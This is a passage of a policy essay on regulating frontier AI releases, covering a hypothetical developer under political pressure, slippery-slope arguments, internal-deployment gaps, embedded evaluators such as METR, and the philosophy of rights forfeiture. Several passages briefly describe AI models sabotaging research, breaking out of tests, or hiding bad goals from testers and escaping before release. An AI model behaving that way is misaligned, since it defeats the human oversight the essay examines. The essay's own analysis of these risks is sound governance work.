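Whether Merrow gives in also depends on what the favour costs. Suppose it would lose $5 billion by selling a division cheaply to a friend of the president, $1 billion in lost customers by dropping its ban on mass surveillance, and nothing by ending the columns.

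| Rules and threat | Most Merrow would concede | Sells the division? | Drops the surveillance ban? | Ends the columns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rules, certain threat | $10.8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tight rules, certain threat | $3.2 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loose rules, one chance in four | $2.7 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tight rules, one chance in four | $0.8 billion | No | No | Yes |

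The columns stop in every row, unless the chief executive values writing them at hundreds of millions of dollars. Time limits and quick appeals make expensive demands fail, but an official who only wants a critic to keep quiet is asking for much less. To protect the columns, the law would have to forbid the bargain, for example by banning unrelated conditions, or make the threat so hard to carry out that Merrow hardly believes it.

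### What the calculation leaves out

Merrow will want to release another model next year. If it gives in now, the official learns that threats work, so Merrow might refuse a $1 billion favour to avoid facing similar demands at every release. But the official can also punish a refusal at every release, which makes holding out more expensive, so repeated dealings could push Merrow either way. Concern for its reputation probably makes Merrow more likely to refuse, since engineers and customers with no interest in surveillance may still leave a company that changes its terms under pressure.

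The official has something to lose too. If hospitals are waiting for the model, a block that looks like a grudge could anger a lot of voters. It could also damage the government's other plans, such as exporting AI. A tech industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that American AI is harder to sell abroad if customers think Washington might switch it off. The source had an interest in saying so, but a foreign hospital choosing a supplier would reasonably consider that risk. A government that wants AI exports therefore bears some of the harm from its own threat, which makes the threat less believable.

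Rivals make the problem worse. A competitor that picked up a quarter of Merrow's lost sales would gain $500 million for every month of the block and would have good reason to want it to last. Some customers would never come back. Other companies can also help to start a block. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the June order against Anthropic. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so this is a poor example of a rival's influence. Still, when an agency has wide discretion, a phone call from one well-connected executive may be enough to prompt a block.

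### Companies that profit from discretion

Merrow has so far been a victim, but some developers might like a regulator with wide discretion. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) builds this argument on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They use "chokepoint effect" to mean a state's ability to control others' access to the crucial points of a network. A "Chokepoint State" organizes its administration around such points to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

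The article applies this idea to the June order. Developers are to give the government access to certain models 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long the partners will have a model before everyone else gets it. Developers help the government choose the partners and design the framework, and the order mentions no other participants. A large developer could gain a privileged position, the state's endorsement and a market with fewer competitors. The law firm A&O Shearman noted the lack of criteria for trusted partners and urged companies to approach the agencies early.

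Leverage works differently on a favoured company, which may give the administration something in return for a head start on its rivals. Many of the proposed limits on a release control depend on developers suing when the agency oversteps, but a developer that expects to benefit from the agency's discretion may choose not to. Some companies may want even closer ties to the state. In July, Fortune's *Anthropic's Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026) listed among the week's news that OpenAI wanted the government to take a 5% stake in it, which would give the government a financial interest in a company whose models it reviews.

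However, the order is voluntary, and the article admits that it may have no effect. Most of the opportunities for favouritism come from the classified benchmarks and the undefined partners. If Congress instead required every model of similar capability to pass the same published test, officials would have fewer chances to favour particular companies. The article expects a mandatory version to lock in the same relationships. That is a fair prediction if Congress simply enacts the June process. It is less convincing for a biology test that any competent laboratory could repeat, although the same few companies would very likely offer to help write that law too.

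### How the task grows

A power can also spread when nobody abuses it. Suppose Merrow's agency is honest and only wants to apply its biology test properly. It suspects that some developers submit a weaker version of a model than the one they sell, so it asks for the right to check training records. In the records, it finds that engineers at one company are using an untested model internally, and that this model is very good at breaking into computer networks. Lawmakers would look foolish if they ignored this, so they add a hacking test and a rule on internal use. Each step is reasonable, but ten years later the agency has a say in training, security and internal deployment as well as release.

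Economists have studied this pattern in other fields. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes, cites Sanford Ikeda's analysis of how state intervention in the economy inherently tends to expand.

If companies have to test their models, somebody will want to check the tests, and this may be happening on a small scale in Washington. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that developers must test their products before release and tell the government about problems. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force was also considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself, and Kupor discussed outside auditors.

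In the same interview Kupor pressed companies on the electricity and water that their data centres use. This does not necessarily show that the safety review had spread to utility bills, because the pressure over electricity began separately. Seven technology companies had signed a pledge on electricity costs in March, three months before the June order, and the pressure would probably have continued without any review of models.

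### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) explains how to separate real slippery slopes from imagined ones. He defines a slippery slope as a situation where a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will make a decision you oppose. Even when the two decisions are easy to tell apart, a sensible line between them doesn't help much if other voters, legislators or judges will draw it somewhere else.

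His clearest example is a vote on street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. The cost of installation leads 30% of each proposal's would-be supporters to vote against it. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42% and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. A few years later the cameras are already up, so adding face recognition costs almost nothing, and it passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the voters who wanted plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

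Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a first measure would give the government, and what else these would make easier. For a release control, the answer depends on which later step people fear. A public laboratory that tests every new model with a thousand questions about viruses could add a thousand about tariffs for very little money. Some people who would never have paid for an agency to police the political opinions of AI models might be happy to use an existing one. There is some demand for such policing, since Cato reports that the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice. But a virus laboratory would not make it easier for the government to choose Merrow's board or approve its budget. It is therefore much more plausible that biology tests would lead to political tests than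 that they would lead to the government running the company.

Enforcement can create a slippery slope as well. Some people dislike a rule but dislike seeing others flout it even more, so they will vote for tougher enforcement of a rule they would not have chosen. Volokh missed an example of this when he wrote in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear hats and sunglasses. This would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. A developer that hides its best model from the testers would create similar pressure for inspections.

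None of this makes expansion inevitable. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain ones and 30% want face recognition, and everybody prefers the middle option to the opposite extreme, the moderates can vote with the supporters of face recognition to get cameras, then with the opponents of cameras to block face recognition. A first step can also reduce support for the next one. If harmless models kept failing the biology tests, voters would be less willing to pay for hacking tests. Some later steps would happen even without the first. A model that can break into hospitals is a problem whether an agency's inspectors or the hospitals discover it, and a new rule in response may be a good idea.

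Someone who opposes a release control because of what it might lead to has to name the later step and explain why it would be bad. They also have to explain how the control would make that step more likely, including whose votes would change, and estimate by how much. Suppose the chance that the government will control what models say about politics within ten years is 10% without a biology test and 13% with one (these numbers are also invented). The opponent should weigh only the extra three percentage points against the benefit of catching dangerous models, because the 10% risk exists without the test.

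Volokh also suggests that a constitutional right can make the first step safer. If courts reliably stop the government from punishing a model's political answers, a person who fears political testing has less reason to oppose biology testing. A practical obstacle might also work. In the camera example, installing the cameras doesn't make the next step easier if they are very expensive to convert. Merrow's agency could create a similar obstacle by hiring an outside biology laboratory and requiring it to give up its access to the model after each test. The laboratory would have no staff to grade answers about tariffs, and a government that wanted them graded would have to ask for the money.

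## The case that controlling release is not enough

Dwarkesh Patel fears that a release control will expand too far. Other critics think it comes too late, because much of the danger arises before anyone outside the company can use the model. Even if Merrow's agency never goes beyond biology, its order leaves the company's engineers free to use the blocked model.

### What can go wrong before release

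An AI model can do harm as soon as it exists, whereas a car does little harm while it is parked at the factory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use alone could pose an unacceptable risk, and called for rules covering all of development. The table shows that blocking release would do little about most of the dangers at Merrow.

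| What goes wrong | What a block on release does about it | An order that might help |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government steals the weights | Nothing, since the weights are on Merrow's servers either way | Fix the security hole by a set date |
| The model sabotages the research it is helping with | Nothing, since engineers can keep using it | Stop or restrict internal use |
| An employee leaks a secret training method | Nothing, since the secret is not a model | Vet the staff who know it |
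| The model breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July | Nothing, since the test comes first | Isolate the test from the internet |
| A customer gets help with a pathogen | Prevents it, unless somebody steals the model | Block the release |

A developer's best model can stay inside the company for a long time. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, reports that Anthropic started using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, mentions another internal model, "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

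Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that rules for frontier AI concentrate on systems offered to outside users, and that vague definitions of what a law covers could leave internal systems exempt from its duties.

In June 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how AI systems might escape human control, similarly objected that Anthropic's framework neglects risky internal deployment. This is only partly true of its reporting duties. Under Anthropic's proposal, the six-monthly risk report would have to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones the developer sells. But a system card, which describes a single model, would be due only when the developer offers that model for general access. A developer that started using a dangerous model internally the day after publishing its risk report could therefore wait almost six months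 before telling the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes requiring a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close this gap.

Greenblatt's objection is stronger against the remedies. The agency could seek a ban on "deployment" of further models, or limits on access to models already deployed. The framework uses "internal deployment" elsewhere, so a court might decide that the ban covers use by Merrow's own engineers, though Merrow's lawyers would certainly argue that it covers only release to customers.

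### Could a block make things worse?

A developer that can't sell its model can still use it to build the next one. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two estimates of how much Mythos sped up Anthropic's own research. Employees informally put it at around 4 times, and Greenblatt at 1.55 times. Suppose Merrow's regulator blocks the release of a similar model for six months but allows internal use. In that time, Merrow's researchers would do about nine months' work at Greenblatt's figure, or about two years' work at the employees' figure, while everyone outside the company still had the old model.

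*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against release control because of this gap. Suppose a company uses an AI with bad goals to automate its research. That AI could pass its goals on to a successor powerful enough to take over the world. By the time anybody asked whether to release the successor, it might be able to hide its goals from testers or escape. If release were delayed, the public and most of the government would also know less about what AI can do, and fewer people could use it for defence. The author therefore opposes delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the author would even prefer companies to release them before using them for that research.

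The author admits to being far from confident in this argument, and Merrow's case shows why. Merrow's model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and releasing it would immediately give strangers that help. The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release would also help rival developers speed up their research. The argument is a good reason to give the regulator an additional power over the internal use of some models, but not to let Merrow sell this one.

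### Rules for the developer

Once a law covers theft, research and internal use, it may make more sense to regulate the developer than each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues for this approach. Its sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

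They think a law triggered by the properties of a model would soon go out of date. The computing power used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California bill that Newsom vetoed. A model can also do better when it is given more time to work on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. And lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power that one model uses to produce data for another.

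A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. A spending threshold has neither fault, but it misses small companies, so it would fail if dangerous models became cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some risks come from models used together. Suppose Merrow has one model that can carry out long projects but lacks specialist knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker one that has this knowledge but can't plan. Each might pass the biology test, yet the two together might be dangerous. Other risks come from events at the company rather than from a model's properties. A spy might steal a training method, a new employee might sabotage the security systems, or managers might secretly abolish an internal safety committee. Ball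 and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to address the risks of a developer's activities "considered as a whole". By this they mean a wider list of safety duties, not general control of the company. A light version would require a developer to tell the government or the public at regular intervals about new capabilities, tests, insider threats and important internal uses. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The paper's most demanding example is nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. They endorse only transparency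 of some kind and take no position on the rest.

None of these versions would let an official set Merrow's prices or edit its chief executive's columns, but the strictest would come much closer to general control than the biology test does. Security clearances would give the state a say in whom Merrow employs. An operating licence would put the whole company at risk in any dispute, whereas the biology test puts only one model at risk. The limits on the regulator would also be harder to enforce. When a law covers only models, a judge can at least ask whether an order is about a model. Under a law that covers every catastrophic risk in a company, nearly everything depends on how the law defines such a risk, which makes Patel's worry about elastic words more serious.

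Light regulation of the whole company, though, could give the state less leverage than regulating one release. A release control makes Merrow wait for an official when each day of delay costs it $20 million. A report due every six months doesn't hold up sales, so the official has much less to threaten Merrow with, even though the report covers far more of the company.

### Seeing widely and commanding narrowly

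A regulator can have the right to inspect almost everything a developer does but order very little. Inspectors at Merrow might read its training records, watch how engineers use new models and test the locks on its servers. The law might let them order Merrow to do only two things: stop using or selling a model that fails a published test, and repair a named security hole by a deadline. If they learned that Merrow planned to cut its prices or hire a former senator, they could do nothing about it.

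Some developers already let outsiders inspect their models without letting them give the company orders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR reviewed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

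Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR so that evaluators could understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their conclusions without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosafety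 nonprofit that conducts narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. UA.News reports that OpenAI has also promised to bring outside evaluators into the company.

The METR arrangement shows that an outsider can see much of a developer's work without running any of it. It is weaker evidence on whether the outsider could stop something dangerous. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote after Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September but before the company announced the terms. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

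The October terms addressed some of these concerns by giving METR control over publication, but METR's presence in the building still depends on Anthropic's agreement. If METR found that engineers were using a dangerous model carelessly, it could warn the public, but Anthropic could continue anyway. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave.

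### When the inspector works for the state

A state inspector would fix the weakness Gyges raises, because the company couldn't withdraw access after a bad report. But other parts of the government would have powers that METR lacks. Suppose an inspector looking for careless use of the blocked model comes across a draft of the chief executive's next column and a list of employees with work visas. METR could do little with either. A government could warn a minister about the column and send the list to the immigration service, without using any power over AI except the power to inspect.

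A regulator that can inspect much of a company's work can therefore gain leverage over it, even if the regulator can give orders about only a small part. A law could reduce this problem by forbidding inspectors to share what they find except for listed safety purposes, and by giving Merrow a quick way to enforce the ban in court. The ban would stop an open transfer of files more easily than an informal conversation. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the American government, but it gives Merrow little protection once an inspector is lawfully inside.

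The public would probably also learn less about what inspectors find. METR's influence comes mainly from being able to publish its findings. A government might classify the same finding, perhaps with good reason if it describes how to steal the model's weights. The public would then have to trust both the company and its inspector.

The separation between inspecting a developer and giving it orders can also fail inside an agency. Anthropic's framework would forbid the enforcing agency to act on its own opinion of the risk, but it also suggests that a government body could eventually do the evaluations. If the enforcing agency did them, its officials could write the finding that allowed them to act, and the rule would do very little to restrain them.

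### Thompson's warning about private power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that a state would accept a limited role if AI became powerful enough. His essay "Anthropic and Alignment", about the company's dispute with the Pentagon, takes up Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons (central passage quoted in Gruber, 2026). Thompson argues that America can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he says, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. He accepts that current models don't rival the military. But if they are heading that way, he sees only two outcomes. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or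 removes Amodei.

Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, called Thompson's argument a case for fascism. Gruber took it as a case against letting the heads of defence contractors set defence policy. In an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show, Thompson said the piece was "not a normative article" and that he wished he had said so in it. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to people with power, not to himself. He thought the supply-chain designation was probably too broad, and he wanted Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance.

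The disclaimer is convincing about the threat to destroy Anthropic. But Thompson also makes a moral argument. He objects that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public, and in the interview he said that leaving such decisions to an executive is giving up on the democratic process. That is a reason for the state to have the last word, regardless of what it is likely to do.

His argument is plausible as a prediction. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic over two restrictions long before anybody thought its models could defeat an army. But Thompson also gives reasons to doubt that AI will follow the path of nuclear weapons, which began as a government programme. Developers and their suppliers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he thinks they can sustain this only by selling to everyone. A government that wrecked a developer, or kept its models for the army, would cut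 off the sales that pay for the next models. Even a government that cares only about power therefore has a strong reason to leave the companies mostly in private hands.

Noah Smith's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026) justifies the predicted outcome. Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, argues that a state must have a monopoly on force to make laws or protect anybody. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannons. He thinks that if AI becomes more powerful than all these weapons, its makers must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

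Smith's examples don't fully support his conclusion. A law against private tanks with working cannons restricts one kind of object, but it doesn't control whom a tank manufacturer hires or what it says about tariffs. Similarly, a state might forbid Merrow from keeping a model that could defeat an army, but leave the rest of the company alone. The state's monopoly on force also doesn't require it to punish a supplier for refusing a contract. Smith himself quotes Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper and thought the Pentagon's rational response was to cancel the contract. Ball saw the threat against the whole company as an attack on private property. He can evidently support safety duties for a whole developer and still object when the government tries to dictate its terms.

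### How much danger would justify general control?

Amodei concedes that later systems may need harsher rules if they come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, but harsher rules needn't give the state control over more of the company. A total ban on training a certain kind of model would be severe but would cover only one activity. Partial control fails only when no list of specific orders would be enough. That might happen if every important decision at Merrow affected the danger, if the company could ignore an order without consequences, or if AI research moved too fast for any procedure to keep up. At the fourfold speed that Anthropic's employees estimated, a developer would do four months' worth of ordinary research during a 30-day hearing.

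Even then, general control has to be safer than what it replaces. Suppose, using invented figures, that narrow powers leave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and that running the companies directly would cut this to 0.6%, but that a government running them would have a 2% chance each year of using their AI to seize permanent power. General control would remove 0.4 percentage points of one risk and add 2 points of the other, so it would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than five times as bad as the seizure of power. If the risk of catastrophe were ten times greater, general control would cut it from 10% to 6%, and would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than half as bad as the seizure of power.

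That second result assumes that the chance of a seizure stays at 2%, but it would probably rise, because an AI powerful enough to create a 10% risk of catastrophe would also be far more useful to a would-be dictator. If the chance of a seizure rose to 20%, the catastrophe would again have to be five times as bad. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. If a state took over the developers because their models had become so dangerous, it would remove one of those checks when that check mattered most.

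## What people forfeit when they endanger others

Governments often control one part of a person's life and leave the rest alone. A court can take away a violent man's guns without choosing his job or reading his letters. Whether companies can also lose some freedoms and keep others is a separate question, but partial control needs explaining even for people. If everyone has a right against coercion, why may anyone coerce a wrongdoer? And if doing wrong removes that right, why may others not treat the wrongdoer however they like?

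A common answer to the first question is forfeiture, the loss of a right through one's own conduct. It differs from waiving a right, which takes consent. In an example from Bell's *Rights Reclamation*, a boxer waives his right not to be punched and gets it back when the match ends. A mugger loses his right to object if his victim punches him, even though he never agreed to be punched.

### Locke's aggressor

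Locke's *Second Treatise on Civil Government* (1690) contains an extreme version of the idea. Locke argues that someone with a settled plan to kill another person enters a state of war with him. The victim may then kill the aggressor for the same reason that he may kill "a wolf or a lion". A captured aggressor has forfeited his life, so his captor may delay killing him and use him as a slave. Locke calls this absolute power over a captive "despotical power". He thinks nobody can give this power away by agreement, because nobody has it over his own life.

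Locke allows a man to kill a robber who only wants his money, because someone who uses force to gain power over him might then take everything else. Critics of release control reason in much the same way when they distrust a small government power because of what the government could do next.

Even so, the aggressor keeps more rights than the comparison with a wolf suggests. A traveller may kill a highway robber but may not take the robber's own money and let him go, since that would also be robbery. The robber's wife and children keep their share of the family's goods because they attacked nobody. Where there are courts, the state of war ends when the force stops, and the victim must then go to court. Locke allows only proportionate punishment for ordinary offences, for the purposes of reparation and restraint. His theory limits who loses rights and when, but sets almost no limit on what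 a captor may do to a captive who has forfeited his life.

Locke's second defence of punishment was that everyone has a right to preserve mankind, according to Pomona College's course notes *Locke on forfeiture and war* (2014). The philosopher A. John Simmons defended a Lockean theory of punishment in 1991 and preferred the argument from forfeiture. According to other Pomona College notes, he did so because the right to preserve mankind would not explain why people may punish every crime, including those that don't endanger mankind, such as stealing a chicken.

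### What a wrongdoer loses

The best-known recent defender of forfeiture is the philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman, in an article of 2012 and a book of 2017. In *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment*, a review of the book, Dolinko explains its central claim that someone who culpably violates another person's rights, or tries to, forfeits the right against punishment in proportion to the wrong. Most theories of punishment begin with its purposes, such as deterrence, but Wellman thinks a good purpose cannot make punishment permissible. Jailing an innocent man might deter a lot of crime, but it would still violate his rights. Bell and Wellman, in *Rights Forfeiture theory*, argue that only forfeiture explains why jailing a guilty man does not violate his rights.

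In Wellman's theory, a wrongdoer need not lose the same right that he violated, so the theory doesn't imply that anyone should torture a torturer. The loss may be even narrower in self-defence. The chapter *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* argues that an attacker loses only his claim against injuries that the defender knows will prevent the attack, not "the right to life", and that he loses this claim only to people who know they must use defensive force. A passer-by who is unaware of the attack and shoots the attacker to steal his watch therefore violates the attacker's rights.

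How much people forfeit depends on the wrong they commit. Bell points out that someone who steals a neighbour's chicken may be open to some punishment, but a state that executed chicken thieves would violate their rights much as if they were innocent.

Most of these losses are also temporary. An attacker regains his right against defensive force as soon as he stops being a threat. A kidnapper regains his right against punishment when he has served a proportionate sentence. Bell argues that the kidnapper can also regain some or all of this right if he compensates the victim and is truly remorseful, but not simply by waiting. Bell's claim is controversial, but hardly anyone disputes the rule about defensive force.

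Wellman puts no comparable limit on who may act when someone forfeits a right. If a thief has forfeited his right against punishment, it seems that any neighbour could lock him up. Wellman accepts that forfeiture alone does not rule this out, because he wants a theory that anarchists and supporters of the state can share. He then rules out vigilantes with a separate argument about legitimate states. His answer is consistent, but it bases the rule against private punishment on a theory of government rather than on anything the thief did.

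Wellman had the most trouble deciding whether forfeiture depends on the purpose of the treatment. Dolinko describes a woman, Lucretia, who has committed a crime that would justify a year in prison, though nobody suspects her of it. The authorities need a scapegoat for something else, so they fake evidence and jail her for a year. If she had already lost her right against a year in prison, it is hard to see how they have wronged her. Wellman eventually concludes that wrongdoers lose only their right against punishment and keep their right against harsh treatment imposed for unrelated reasons. Lucretia's year in jail therefore violates her rights and doesn't count towards the punishment for her real crime.

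This limit matters most to anyone who worries about leverage. An official with genuine grounds for acting against someone might use them to pursue an unrelated grievance, and on Wellman's final view those grounds do not excuse that.

### Why the right disappears

The most serious objection, which Simmons states although he defends the theory, is that saying criminals forfeit their rights adds nothing to saying that punishment is justified, unless we can explain why they lose those rights. Wellman admits that he has no new explanation. He finds the claim intuitive and replies that every argument has to start somewhere. Dolinko calls this the theory's biggest flaw, because Wellman assumes the claim that is in dispute.

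The gap also makes the limits of forfeiture less secure. Without knowing why a burglar loses his right not to be imprisoned, it is hard to be confident about why he keeps his right to publish a newspaper. Self-defence is easier to explain, because if an attacker had a right not to be stopped while stabbing someone, the victim's right not to be stabbed would be worth very little. Some philosophers think nobody ever had such a right, so the attacker has nothing to forfeit. On either view, the reason for using force against him is to protect the victim, and force that protects nobody needs some other justification.

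### Necessity and proportionality

Two rules based on that reason limit what a defender may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) defines proportionality as the requirement that the bad effects of defence not be excessive relative to the good it achieves. A woman about to be slapped may not use a flamethrower, even if nothing else would stop the slap. Necessity requires the defender to use the morally best available way of averting the threat. If breaking a murderer's arm would stop him just as surely as killing him, killing him is wrong even though it would be proportionate.

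The best option sometimes does more harm than the alternative. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, considers a victim who can either break the threatener's arm or do a smaller injury to a bystander. The victim should break the arm, because the threatener has made himself liable to that harm and the bystander has not. One way to explain this is to give less weight to harm to the threatener. Suppose the broken arm scores 10 and the bystander's injury scores 6 (both numbers are invented). If harm to the threatener counts for half, the arm scores 5 and becomes the better choice. Harm to the threatener still counts for something, so if a shout would stop him, the victim has to shout instead.

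Whether killing an attacker is necessary also depends on the odds. If killing him has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, killing probably counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing may not count as necessary.

Philosophers disagree about whether unnecessary force wrongs the person who suffers it. Suppose a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, and the victim, who has a parachute and could jump safely, shoots him instead. Some think the gunman had lost only his right against necessary force, so the shot violated his rights. Others think he had lost his right against force altogether, so the shot was wrong without wronging him. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, separates innocent aggressors, who lose only their right against necessary defence, from culpable ones, who also lose some rights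 against unnecessary force. Another view is that everyone, however badly they have behaved, keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could easily avoid. None of these philosophers thinks the victim should have shot, but they disagree about whether the gunman has a complaint, which would matter a good deal to a lawmaker deciding who may sue over excessive force.

### Dangerous people who have done nothing wrong

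Wellman's theory requires a culpable wrong, but people can be dangerous without committing one. A person is liable to prevention if others may proportionately restrain them because they pose a threat, whether or not they deserve punishment. The table shows which of five people, each about to kill an innocent person, have lost the right not to be killed in defence under each of three theories described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

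| Who is about to kill | If liability needs blame | If it needs moral responsibility | If posing the threat is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jealous man attacking a rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A homeowner aiming at a harmless visitor, whom she reasonably takes for his murderous twin | No | Yes | Yes |
| A careful driver who loses control of a well-kept car | No | Yes | Yes |
| A caller whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb | No | No | Yes |
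| A woman blown down a well onto a man at the bottom | No | No | Yes |

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the view in the last column. She thinks the falling woman has no right to kill the man below her and therefore has a duty not to. The woman will break that duty by landing on him, even though she cannot help it. Critics reply that a falling stone has no right to kill either, and nobody thinks stones violate rights. Thomson could answer that only moral agents have duties. She has more trouble with a person who innocently blocks somebody's escape from a fire. She thinks nobody may harm that person to get out, yet harming a malicious blocker seems permissible, and both block the exit in the same way.

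On McMahan's theory (middle column), the driver knew that driving carries some risk and chose to drive, so if somebody has to die, it is fairer that she does. The caller had no reason to suspect his phone, and the falling woman made no choice at all. The theory's weakness is that the driver's chance of killing someone on any one trip was also tiny. Letting a pedestrian blow her up while protecting the caller therefore depends heavily on a small difference in what the driver and the caller could foresee.

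These disputes are hard because the only remedy in each case is to kill someone. Quarantine is an everyday case with a much milder remedy. Suppose a traveller catches a dangerous infection through no fault of her own, and health officials order her to stay at home for fourteen days. She has committed no offence and deserves no punishment. On Thomson's view, she is already a threat to the people she would infect. On McMahan's view, she seems more like the caller until she learns that she is infectious, and more like the driver if she then goes to a crowded market.

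Officials could also defend the order as the lesser evil, arguing that she keeps her right to go out but the danger to other people outweighs it. The order is then justified only if its benefit is much larger than the harm to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a widespread intuition that people harmed on this ground are owed compensation. If she has lost the right, she has no such claim. The choice of theory could therefore determine whether the state should pay her lost wages.

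On any of these grounds, the infection limits what the state can order. If a reliable test on day five shows that she can't infect anyone, the state has no reason to keep her at home for the other nine days. The infection also gives it no reason to read her email or stop her from criticising the health minister online.

### A court takes away a man's guns

A well-documented American case of limited prevention began in December 2019, when Zackey Rahimi argued with his girlfriend in a Texas parking lot. He dragged her back to his car and shoved her in, and her head hit the dashboard. When he noticed a witness, he got a gun and fired as his girlfriend ran away. He later threatened to shoot her if she reported him.

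She went to court anyway. In February 2020 the court found that he had committed family violence, would probably do so again, and posed "a credible threat" to her or their child's physical safety. Its order suspended his gun licence for two years and barred him from threatening her or her family and from contacting her except about the child.

A federal law makes it a crime to possess a gun while under such an order. Police later suspected Rahimi of at least five more shootings, searched his home, and found a pistol, a rifle and a copy of the order. He argued that the federal law violated his constitutional right to bear arms, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). It held that the law may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to another person's physical safety.

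The judgment depends on limits much like the philosophers'. The federal ban applies only if the person had notice of the hearing and a chance to speak, lasts only as long as the restraining order, and takes away only the right to have guns. The U.S. Supreme Court compared it with old surety laws, under which a magistrate could make someone suspected of future violence post a bond. Like the ban, these laws did not require a criminal conviction. In nineteenth-century Massachusetts, a magistrate could demand a bond from a person who went about armed only if someone with reasonable cause to fear him complained. The armed person could answer the complaint and get an exception if he needed the weapon for self-defence, and the bond could last no more than six months at a time.

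The government also argued, much more broadly, that Rahimi could be disarmed because he was not "responsible". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the word was too vague. The Court's history of English gun law gives a good reason for caution. An act of 1662 let the king's agents seize weapons from anyone they judged dangerous to the peace, and over the centuries English authorities disarmed political opponents and disfavoured religious groups as well as highwaymen. Officials have much less room to disarm people for their politics or religion when they must show a court that a man threatens a particular person's safety.

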